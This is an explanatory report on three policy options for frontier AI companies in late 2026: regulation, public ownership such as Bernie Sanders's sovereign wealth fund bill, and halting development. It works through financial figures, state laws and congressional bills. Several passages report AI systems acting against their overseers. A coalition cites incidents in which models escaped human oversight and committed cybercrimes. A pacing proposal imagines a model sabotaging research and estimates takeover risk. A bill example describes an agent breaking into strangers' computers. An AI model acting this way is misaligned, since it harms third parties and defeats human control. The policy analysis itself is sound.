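# Regulating profit-seeking AI companies, owning them publicly, or halting advanced AI development

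## The three proposals and the terms they use

A small number of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and nearly all of these companies answer to investors. Whether this should continue has become a political question. Some people would keep the companies privately owned and regulate them. Others want the public to own them, partly or fully. Still others want to halt development of the most advanced systems, whoever owns them. These groups often fail to address each other's arguments, partly because they worry about different harms.

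### Who builds advanced AI, and with whose money

A *frontier developer* is a company or public body that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can hold a conversation, write software and carry out long tasks on their own. The leading American ones are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's SpaceX also train models. China's developers are mostly private or partly private firms too. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes Beijing's method as "state steering", in which officials influence the firms through registration rules, government purchasing and access to computing power, mostly without changing who owns them.

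Computing is the main expense in this business. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had a "run rate" of about $81 billion at the end of October. A run rate projects the sales of a short recent period over a whole year, so for a growing company it is higher than an estimate based on earlier sales. Four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion. Anthropic has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity. About half of that falls before the end of 2030, and under some of the contracts the company must pay even for capacity it does not use.

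Investors have so far been willing to back such promises. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) estimates that Anthropic had already raised $141 billion by October and still held $131 billion.

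OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays reports that the company's revenue run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and about 20% below its expectations. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate, so the comparison with Anthropic's $81 billion is rough. OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more in 2026 than it takes in. In June, Fortune (2026) gave its latest valuation as $852 billion.

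The biggest spenders are the technology giants that own the data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital spending of $720–740 billion for 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent more than $210 billion of it in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a figure of up to $828 billion for five companies. Not all of this money goes to AI, but AI accounts for the surge. The giants also own parts of the specialist AI companies. In October 2025, Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion (Fortune, 2025).

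### Companies, public benefit corporations and public projects

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are ordinary companies, whose directors owe their duties to the shareholders. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Elon Musk's offer to buy Twitter for far more than its advisers thought it was worth. In his example, the directors could not properly have refused, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum.

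OpenAI and Anthropic have instead chosen to be *public benefit corporations*. Such a company has private shareholders and can pay them profits, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, says its board must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The law does not specify how much weight each should get. Experts told ABC News that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. The few public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker, are far smaller.

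Both companies have added controls of their own. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect and remove a majority of its board. The seven co-founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and neither that share nor the trust's shares give any right to profits. Anyone who buys Anthropic stock therefore gets a claim on its earnings but very little control over it. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders will largely run the company, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a business in 2019. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* explains that this business is now a public benefit corporation controlled by a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation's interest in the business was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according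 to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

Public projects exist on a much smaller scale, and *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) lists several. India pays for computing capacity that domestic developers can use and may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI. The European Union is raising money for large computing centres, and the Gulf states invest through their sovereign wealth funds. In April 2026, Britain started a £500 million fund to invest in British AI companies (Hajdari, *Public ownership of AI?*), which is less than Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend in a day.

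### Two questions: who owns the developer, and what it may build

The debate often merges two separate questions. One is about ownership, meaning who receives the profits and who appoints the people in charge. The other is about permission, meaning which systems a developer may train and release, and who decides. The Cairo Review argues that in the United States the battleground is "no longer ownership but authority".

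Ownership of an AI company and control over what it does can change independently. In 2026 the American government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, because officials believed that users could get around its safeguards, but the company's ownership did not change. Kalash recommends a small government shareholding, with its voting rights capped or suspended and no power over what the models produce. Citizens would share in the profits, and the company would continue to build what it had planned.

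| Proposal | Who owns the developer | What the developer may build |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Private investors, as now | Whatever meets the rules |
| Public ownership | A public body, in part or in full | Whatever the new owners decide, within the law |
| Moratorium | No change required | Nothing of the halted kind, for as long as the halt lasts |

Each row covers a wide range of policies. Regulation can mean *liability*, a legal duty to pay for harm after it happens, *licensing*, a rule that an activity or product needs official approval beforehand, or something much weaker, such as a duty to report test results. *Public ownership* ranges from a *public stake*, meaning shares in a private company held by or for the public, to *nationalisation*, the transfer of the whole company to the state. It also includes *public AI*, models or computing facilities that public institutions build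 and run themselves. The public's influence over a company depends heavily on the size of its stake. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5%, while Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed 50%, enough to give the public real influence over decisions. A *moratorium* is a binding halt to a defined kind of AI development, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. It need not affect AI products already on sale.

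A government could nationalise a developer and then build at full speed, or it could stop all frontier training without buying any shares. The proposals can also overlap, since a licence whose conditions no developer can yet meet is effectively a moratorium.

Some people reject all three proposals. They would leave developers in private hands, subject to the same laws as any other business, with no special limit on what they train. Some are wary even of voluntary testing. The Cairo Review mentions opponents of regulation who worry that giving officials early access to models normalizes government gatekeeping.

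### Externalities and races

Much of the argument turns on a concept from economics. An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. Suppose that a company can earn $1 billion by releasing a new model, and that the release carries a 1% chance of an accident that would cost other people $300 billion. The expected cost to others is 1% of $300 billion, which is $3 billion. The company sees a gain of $1 billion and goes ahead. Taking everyone together, the company included, the release loses $2 billion on average. (The sum leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay, which could be large.)

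Now suppose $400 million of extra testing would cut the expected cost to others from $3 billion to $500 million. With the testing, the release is worth $100 million to everyone taken together, which is the company's $1 billion profit less $400 million for testing and $500 million in expected cost to others. But the testing reduces the company's own profit from $1 billion to $600 million. If the company considers only its own profit, it will skip the tests, even if it knows all these figures.

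Regulation tries to make the company bear the missing $3 billion as a cost, or orders it to run the tests. Public ownership replaces the people who weigh the company's costs and benefits. A moratorium prohibits the release. Externalities can also be benefits. A developer that publishes a good safety technique helps rivals who paid nothing towards it, so it may spend too little on finding one.

Competition adds a further difficulty. In a *race*, each developer or state gains by being first, so each moves faster than all would choose together. A developer in a race may see the danger and still hurry, because a rival will take the business if it waits. Mowshowitz finds this reasoning in Anthropic's prospectus. The company plans to have AI do more and more of the work of improving AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. States can race too. Sarah Kreps,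 who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, wondered in an interview for ABC News whether American companies would loosen their models' safeguards under pressure from less restrictive Chinese ones. All three camps are therefore interested in a *common rule*, a limit that binds every competitor at once, as opposed to one competitor's restraint.

### The harms at issue

The word "harm" covers at least five different things in this debate.

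- AI products can injure the people who use them or come into contact with them, for instance by giving false information or by making surveillance easier.
- Workers may lose their jobs while the gains, and the influence that goes with them, collect in the hands of a few founders and investors. In a 2025 Harvard poll that Hajdari cites, about 70% of college students saw AI as a threat to their future jobs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that the effect on jobs has so far been smaller than many in the field expected.
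- Data centres need a great deal of electricity and water, and their neighbours may end up paying for it. Senator Josh Hawley wants to stop new construction until the companies agree to supply their own.
- People can misuse AI on purpose, to break into computer systems or to help make biological weapons. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security holes in software.
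- People may lose control of AI itself. *Misalignment* is the pursuit by an AI system of goals its developers did not intend. In a weak system this is a nuisance. The fear concerns systems capable enough to resist correction, and above all *superintelligence*, AI that outperforms the best humans in essentially every intellectual task.

None of the three proposals is aimed at every harm on the list. A public wealth fund that holds AI shares would spread the profits more widely, but it could not make models safer unless its shares carried votes. Product rules and liability are suited to injuries that a court can trace to a particular company, but they are harder to apply to a decline in employment that no single developer caused. A halt to training more powerful models most directly addresses the fear of losing control, though it would leave today's products on the market with any faults they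 have. Two people who agree on the facts about AI can therefore back different proposals if one is concerned about unemployment and the other about extinction.

### The position in December 2026

Private companies still do the vast majority of frontier AI development, and they are raising more of their money on the stock market. Anthropic's shares stood 45% above their offer price on December 4, and OpenAI plans to list in 2027. The American government does not require a licence to train or release a frontier model, although bills before Congress would change that. A presidential order from June created a voluntary 30-day procedure through which developers can let officials examine a model before release. President Trump has spoken favourably of making the public "partners" in AI. Altman told Senator Bernie Sanders that he supported a public stake in principle but could not accept 50%, and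 they did not reach a deal. No binding moratorium is in force, though calls for a halt continue and Anthropic has proposed ways for developers to coordinate a pause if their systems become too powerful.

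## The case for regulating companies that seek profit

Supporters of regulation assume that AI companies will pursue profit. They want laws that make the most profitable course a safe one, so that safety does not depend on the companies being well-meaning.

### Fears about AI as fears about capitalism

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the diagnosis its best-known wording in a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, when he said that most fears about AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism". In the passage, which appears in kottke.org's *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*, Chiang imagines a world like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. He thinks people there would worry much less about a new technology. A strong safety net makes it less frightening when companies lay people off to cut costs.

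Klein had asked whether people should fear superintelligent AI that copies itself, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. Chiang had just published an essay arguing that such a runaway process is implausible, so his remark rests partly on that doubt. Someone who expects superintelligence can agree with him about jobs and still fear a misaligned system in Denmark.

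The columnist Robert Armstrong makes a similar diagnosis, without Chiang's dismay, in *AI companies are just companies* (Financial Times, 2026). He writes that AI companies will maximise returns to shareholders up to the limits of the law, and that when profit conflicts with a company's own principles, "profit will win every time". He says this is "not to be regretted", because the profit motive has made people free and prosperous and usually serves the common good. The problem he sees is externalities, since corporations pay for harm to others only when someone forces them to.

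Robert Armstrong expects profit to win over caution because of the money already invested. He argues that investors demand a high return and the companies will soon need more money from them, so an executive who is too cautious will lose the job. He has no doubt that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sincerely wants to avoid disaster, but thinks this won't affect the outcome. The argument about executives losing their jobs fits Anthropic less well than an ordinary company, because Anthropic's founders control most of the general votes and people who buy the stock cannot simply vote Amodei out. They can still refuse to buy more stock, which would soon affect a company with such large computing bills ahead of it.

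The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders try to sort AI's faults into technological problems, such as a model mixing up facts, and problems of incentives, such as who benefits from AI and who pays for its electricity (Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders, *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, 2026). In their example, the same AI assistant could free a doctor to spend more time with each patient, or the managers of the practice could use it to give that doctor five times the patients and fire the other four doctors.

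Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders therefore object to pausing AI research, halting data centre construction and even federal screening of frontier models. They think all three treat a social problem as a technical one. They also argue that China's success with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, makes pledges to scale back futile. They would rather steer AI than slow it. They want companies to pay the energy and environmental costs of their products, governments to tax and redistribute the profits and enforce antitrust law, and directors to owe duties to more people than the majority shareholders.

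They understate how much their two groups of problems overlap. They count flattery as a technological problem but attribute it to developers' choice to train models that please users, which is a commercial decision. Their case against pauses is short. The Chinese example suggests that one country's restraint may not hold back another, but it offers little evidence about a common rule that would bind both.

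### How each tool changes a company's calculation

In the earlier example, a release earns a company $1 billion but has a 1% chance of causing a $300 billion accident. Spending $400 million on tests would cut the expected cost to others from $3 billion to $500 million. The table shows the company's expected profit under several rules.

| Rule | Without the tests | With the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $1 billion | $600 million |
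| Full liability, or a tax equal to the expected harm | Loss of $2 billion | $100 million |
| Licence that requires the tests | Nothing, because the company may not release | $600 million |
| Fine of $1 million for skipping the tests, with certain detection | $999 million | $600 million |

Under *liability*, the company counts the expected $3 billion as its own cost, so it runs the tests. Officials need not know the odds, because the company calculates the expected cost itself. Robert Armstrong puts this tool first. He wants lawmakers to look at how the law treats explosives, which are useful but inherently dangerous. American courts generally make people who use explosives for blasting pay for the damage, even if they took all reasonable care. He would also rethink agency law, the rules on when one person is legally responsible for what another does on their behalf, so that it covers AI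 agents.

Liability works only if a court can trace the harm and the company can pay for it. Suppose the developer is worth just $30 billion. It can lose no more than that, so an untested release costs it an expected $300 million in damages. If the tests make an accident six times less likely, they save the company an expected $250 million, which is less than they cost, so a small developer would skip them.

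*Compulsory insurance* addresses this by making someone with enough money pay for the damage. An insurer that covered the full $300 billion would have to charge at least $3 billion for the untested release and $500 million for the tested one. The developer would see the difference in premiums before any accident, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect the developer's work. Nottingham, in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, adds that insurance would make the politics more honest, because a government that thought a product was worth more to society than its developer could earn from it could subsidise the premium openly. At present, the public carries the risk without any such decision. A reader of Nottingham's post replied that even the largest insurers avoid this business, because a fault in one widely used model could bring claims from all the model's customers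 at once.

A *tax on harm* charges the company in advance, whether or not an accident follows. It works well for harm that officials can measure, such as pollution or heavy water use. It is much harder to use against a rare catastrophe, because the tax office would have to estimate the 1% and the $300 billion itself.

*Licensing* removes the option of releasing a model untested. The company is then better off with $600 million than with nothing, even if it doesn't believe in the accident or fear a lawsuit. But officials have to know which tests are good enough and have the staff to check them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, examines one proposal for a check before release. It concludes that the check would bind companies only in proportion to the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small government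 body that would have to keep up with every frontier release.

Audits let outsiders find out whether a company did what it promised, but they have little effect without a penalty. If skipping the tests saves a company $400 million and an authority catches one offender in ten, the fine must exceed $4 billion to make skipping them unprofitable. Better auditing lowers that figure, to just over $400 million if detection is certain.

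*Disclosure* gives information to people who can act on it, such as investors, customers and journalists. Ilan Strauss and Tim O'Reilly would rely on the reports that American law already requires from listed companies (Strauss and O’Reilly, *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah*, 2025). They would add serious AI incidents to the events that a company must report promptly, require a yearly account of how it manages AI risks, and prosecute false claims. They also complained that OpenAI and Anthropic could raise vast sums without public filings, which Anthropic can no longer do since its share sale. Their plan is limited because filings would cover only what matters to investors, which leaves out dangers to strangers that would never cost the company anything. Such disclosure therefore works best alongside liability, which passes other people's losses on to investors.

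*Antitrust law*, which limits monopolies and mergers, mainly affects who gets the gains from AI. Its effect on safety is uncertain. The management scholars Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, cite work by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole on markets where a safer product is slightly worse for the buyer. In such markets, more competition makes it harder for a scrupulous company to win customers, but it also reduces the profit from being unscrupulous, so companies give up less profit by being scrupulous.

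### What the law requires now

States have acted before Congress. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all focus on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. A safety framework is a developer's own account of how it assesses and limits dangerous capabilities.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also bars them from punishing whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises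 the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

None of these laws requires a developer to ask permission before a release. In California, the company also writes the framework that the state then holds it to. The laws also address a narrow range of harms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws define a catastrophic risk as one of death, serious injury or property damage from a "single incident". This definition covers sudden disasters but excludes lost jobs, higher electricity bills and most of what worries Chiang.

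In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have exposed AI developers to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. American states have thus largely set aside liability, the tool that Robert Armstrong thinks matters most. The benefits of transparency depend on how officials use the laws. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices to matter well beyond the state.

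The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them by fining developers or ordering a model off the market. The Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were also due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most of them until as late as December 2027.

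American federal agencies can also use older laws. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), reported that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency is relying on its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive practices. Under that power, a company that breaks a published safety promise may have deceived its customers, even where no AI law applies.

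The state fines are so small that they alone would hardly change a frontier developer's plans. California can demand up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first one. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of about $128,000 a minute, $1 million is roughly eight minutes of sales. Even for the smallest company that New York's law covers, it is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The European maximum for these models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $68 billion a year, that is about $2 billion, enough to outweigh the $400 million cost of the tests in the example. Companies that break the rules can also lose customers in a scandal, and a false public statement can bring lawsuits from shareholders.

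### The proposals before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first serious federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It was the core of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which groups representing industry, labour and civil society had all opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Many objections concerned pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law. The Foundation for American Innovation, which thought the bill unusually promising, explains that the July version would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. A Senate draft in September also included an override of state laws, along with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would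 let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

By December the leading bills had dropped this trade. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

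| Bill | Who tests the models | What a developer needs before release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Independent organisations | No approval and no binding federal safety standard, though the government can block a model |
| MONITOR | Independent organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with government safety standards; the government can block a model |

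MONITOR is a full licensing law. Schiff argues that Congress failed when it let technology companies regulate themselves on social media, and he favours independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Whether these monitors should be private is a practical question. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a market of private assessors would have to start from scratch, and that a government team might be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier developers to examine.

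SAFE AI has the widest range of tools, and Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three. Evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a stranger's computers while carrying out a task, for example, the developer would be liable even if nobody had told the agent to do it. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require companies to preserve a set level of human oversight over AI research. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor, calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Under the outline, the bill would also include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

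The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this timing the draft's biggest problem. The draft has one Republican sponsor, while the other two have none.

Liability is also returning in other proposals. In October a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported. A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers was weaker than the original FRONTIER Act, according to Hashim's (2026) *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Hashim thinks the bill might even have made a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. If Hashim is right, the episode fits Robert Armstrong's prediction and shows why supporters of regulation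 worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favor the firms it oversees.

### Limits on risk and on the pace of development

The strictest form of regulation leaves developers in private hands but limits the danger they may create. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to help build the means to "pace" the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded by proposing domestic rules in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The group mainly fears that AI systems will take over the work of improving AI, after which progress could become too fast for anyone to control.

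The group offers four options, beginning with the easiest to enforce.

1. The government could temporarily stop companies from improving frontier models, for example by making them spend all their computing power on serving customers. This would be a short moratorium.
2. It could require a company to use, say, 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Publication makes cheating unattractive, because a company that used the safety share to build stronger models would be paying for research that its rivals could copy.
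3. It could allow companies to use AI in AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. It could set a maximum level of risk and let each company find its own way of staying below it.

The group considers the fourth option, which relies on *safety cases*, the best in principle. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) contrasts safety cases with the safety frameworks that state laws require. A framework sets out a company's general policy, whereas in a safety case the company has to argue that a particular system is safe, so outsiders can find gaps in the reasoning more easily. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, several independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead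 to an existential catastrophe. The government would compare a weighted average of their estimates with the limit.

A risk limit of this kind would give companies a profit incentive to improve safety. A company that found a safer design, or better ways to monitor its models, could advance further under the same limit. If it caught a model trying to sabotage its research, it would have a commercial reason to withdraw the model. The 70% rule provides no such incentive because it slows careful and careless companies equally.

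To show how a limit might work, the group imagines a full-speed transition from AI that automates all coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. It supposes that this would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It also supposes that, with the safety-case rules, the United States could reduce that risk to around 40% and still stay ahead of China. Spread over three companies, that comes to about 1% per company per month. The numbers are illustrative, and the group says it is highly uncertain about the real ones.

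The total risk depends on how long the transition lasts. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk of causing a takeover every month for 18 months, the chance that at least one would cause a takeover would be about 42%. But the rules are meant to slow the transition down, and over 30 months the same monthly risk would bring that chance to about 60%. To keep it near 40%, each company's average monthly risk would have to fall to about 0.6%.

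Even the lower figure is very high. The group points out that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It accepts such a high limit because it thinks the United States could do no better acting alone. It estimates that if American developers stopped entirely, Chinese developers would catch up in about a year.

The group also names several weaknesses. Companies would press the assessors for favourable estimates. Because the estimates depend on judgement, a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a fixed share of computing power. A limit on near-term risk also gives companies little reason to fund safety research that might take years to produce results.

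Legislators have nevertheless taken up parts of this programme. The SAFE AI draft includes similar growth limits. California's SB 27, introduced on December 7, 2026, would limit the share of computing power that goes to AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make developers wait before using new models for AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill and admits that a year earlier the fear of clumsy or excessive enforcement would have been a reason to oppose it. The Institute for Progress recommends more preparatory work, including talks with China on guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and how to verify that each side follows them.

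### The objection that existing law is enough

Critics of such laws say that companies already answer for the harm they do. People can sue over a defective product, and the Federal Trade Commission did not need an AI law to send its subpoenas. Critics also say that new rules would add cost and delay to products that help people, and might keep some from being released. This worry has influenced federal policy. In 2023 OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government later came to oppose even state regulation, for fear of discouraging AI development.

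Bryan and Teodoridis support this objection with an economic argument. Inventors capture only part of the value of their inventions, so companies tend to do too little research even before regulation makes it more expensive. Officials also have trouble predicting which dangers will matter. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, was more than 100 pages long but did not mention large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Early rules can also lock in an inferior design. Bryan and Teodoridis think this happened with nuclear power, where American regulators in the 1960s favoured a reactor type that was not the most promising for safety or efficiency. They prefer liability to bans in most cases, and would restrict developers in advance only where a harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable.

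Supporters of regulation can accept much of this. Robert Armstrong also prefers liability, and warns against both a monolithic law and rules that protect particular kinds of job. The frontier laws do not apply to most businesses. A start-up selling the doctor's assistant, for example, would fall far below New York's revenue threshold. Bryan and Teodoridis concede that companies will race to market whatever the danger if they enjoy the rewards of a breakthrough without liability for the harm.

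The dispute is sharper over catastrophes, because lawsuits and inquiries come after the event and are little use if the harm is irreversible. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for mandatory government standards and compulsory independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The coalition cited incidents that summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes, and argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies allow. Those incidents make some of the danger foreseeable, which is part of what Bryan and Teodoridis require before restricting a developer in advance, but they do not show whether officials would know how to prevent it. That uncertainty matters most for the AI Futures Project's risk limit, which would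 require assessors to produce a monthly figure for the risk of an event that has never happened.

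## The case for public ownership

Regulators try to make safe conduct profitable, but they leave the same owners in charge. Advocates of public ownership would rather change the owner, because they expect the current owners to keep looking for gaps in the rules and to spend some of their profits on getting the rules weakened. They also appeal to fairness. People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank, argues that the public should share in the gains because the companies trained their models on material that everyone else produced.

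A government can share out the gains by taxing the companies, so the fairness claim alone does not require public ownership. But the argument about who makes the decisions depends on the public owning shares that carry real power over those decisions.

### Four forms of public ownership

A fourth form of public ownership, besides a public stake, nationalisation and public AI, is the state-led project, in which one government or a group of allies would bring developers together to build the most advanced systems. People's Policy Project points out that public stakes are common abroad, citing Norway's telecommunications company.

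| Form | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Public stake | The public gets part of the profits and, if its shares carry votes, part of the control | The other shareholders still want a return, and rivals still compete |
| Nationalisation | Nobody owns shares that rise with profits | Officials may still want speed, for prestige or military advantage |
| Public AI | Customers can choose a model that its builders designed for another purpose | Private developers keep their owners and their goals |
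| State-led or allied project | The companies that join stop racing each other | States outside the project still compete with it |

### A bill to take half the shares

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* as S. 4825 on June 18, 2026. It would impose what it calls an excise tax, payable in stock. Each company would hand over newly created shares until the Treasury held half of every class. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but a 10% stake in the company would shrink to 5%. A company that underpaid would owe 60%.

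Bernie Sanders's office calls this a one-time tax, but the company would owe the fund an equal number of shares whenever it issued more, even to its own staff. If it sold $10 billion of stock to investors, it would have to give the fund another $10 billion of stock for free, which is a serious cost in a business that depends so heavily on outside money.

The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in that much in about 26 hours. The bill's definition of AI business includes data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, and models trained using at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, so many of the companies it covers would not be frontier developers. Because the threshold is based on sales, a company above it would have to pay even if it were making a loss. A start-up whose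 receipts rose from $199 million to $201 million would go from owing nothing to owing half its shares.

Companies that earn most of their money outside AI, such as Google, would have 90 days to split off their AI business. The separated business could not belong to a company outside AI, share directors with one or enter joint ventures with one. Read literally, these rules would also stop Microsoft from keeping its large stake in OpenAI.

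An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint the seven commissioners with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and three from lists submitted by the Speaker of the House. Five seats would be reserved for people who represent labour or public safety and security, or who have experience in AI, privacy or managing large funds. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. But if one party led both chambers, its leaders would write all the lists. They would have to consult a senior member of the other party about the five reserved seats.

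Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own shares in AI companies, have worked for one in the two years before their appointment, or take a job with one for five years after leaving the commission. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

The bill gives the commission five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The commission would put as many representatives on each company's board as its shares allowed. Unlike ordinary directors, the fund's directors could pursue the five goals even at the other shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for it. High returns are not among the goals, so on paper the owner would have a different motive.

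The fund's power would be limited, because half the votes are normally enough to block a motion but not to pass one. The commission could stop a merger that needed the board's approval, but it would need at least one vote from the private side to order managers to stop a training run they had already begun. Anthropic would be especially awkward because the fund would apparently receive a second share like the one that gives the founders most of the general votes, and it is unclear how those votes would be divided between the two shares.

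### Where the $1,000 would come from

Bernie Sanders's office estimates that his proposed fund would be worth $7 trillion at June 2026 valuations (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, which would be about $350 billion, or roughly $1,030 for each of about 340 million people. The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) is wrong because that amount is annual, not monthly. Paying everyone $1,000 a month would use up more than half the fund in a year. Congress would also have to approve the spending, and it could choose health care, education or housing over direct payments.

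The harder problem is raising the cash. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that the fund could not sell its shares and that Bernie Sanders said the money would come from the companies' dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half of the shares and receive the same dividend on each, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion.

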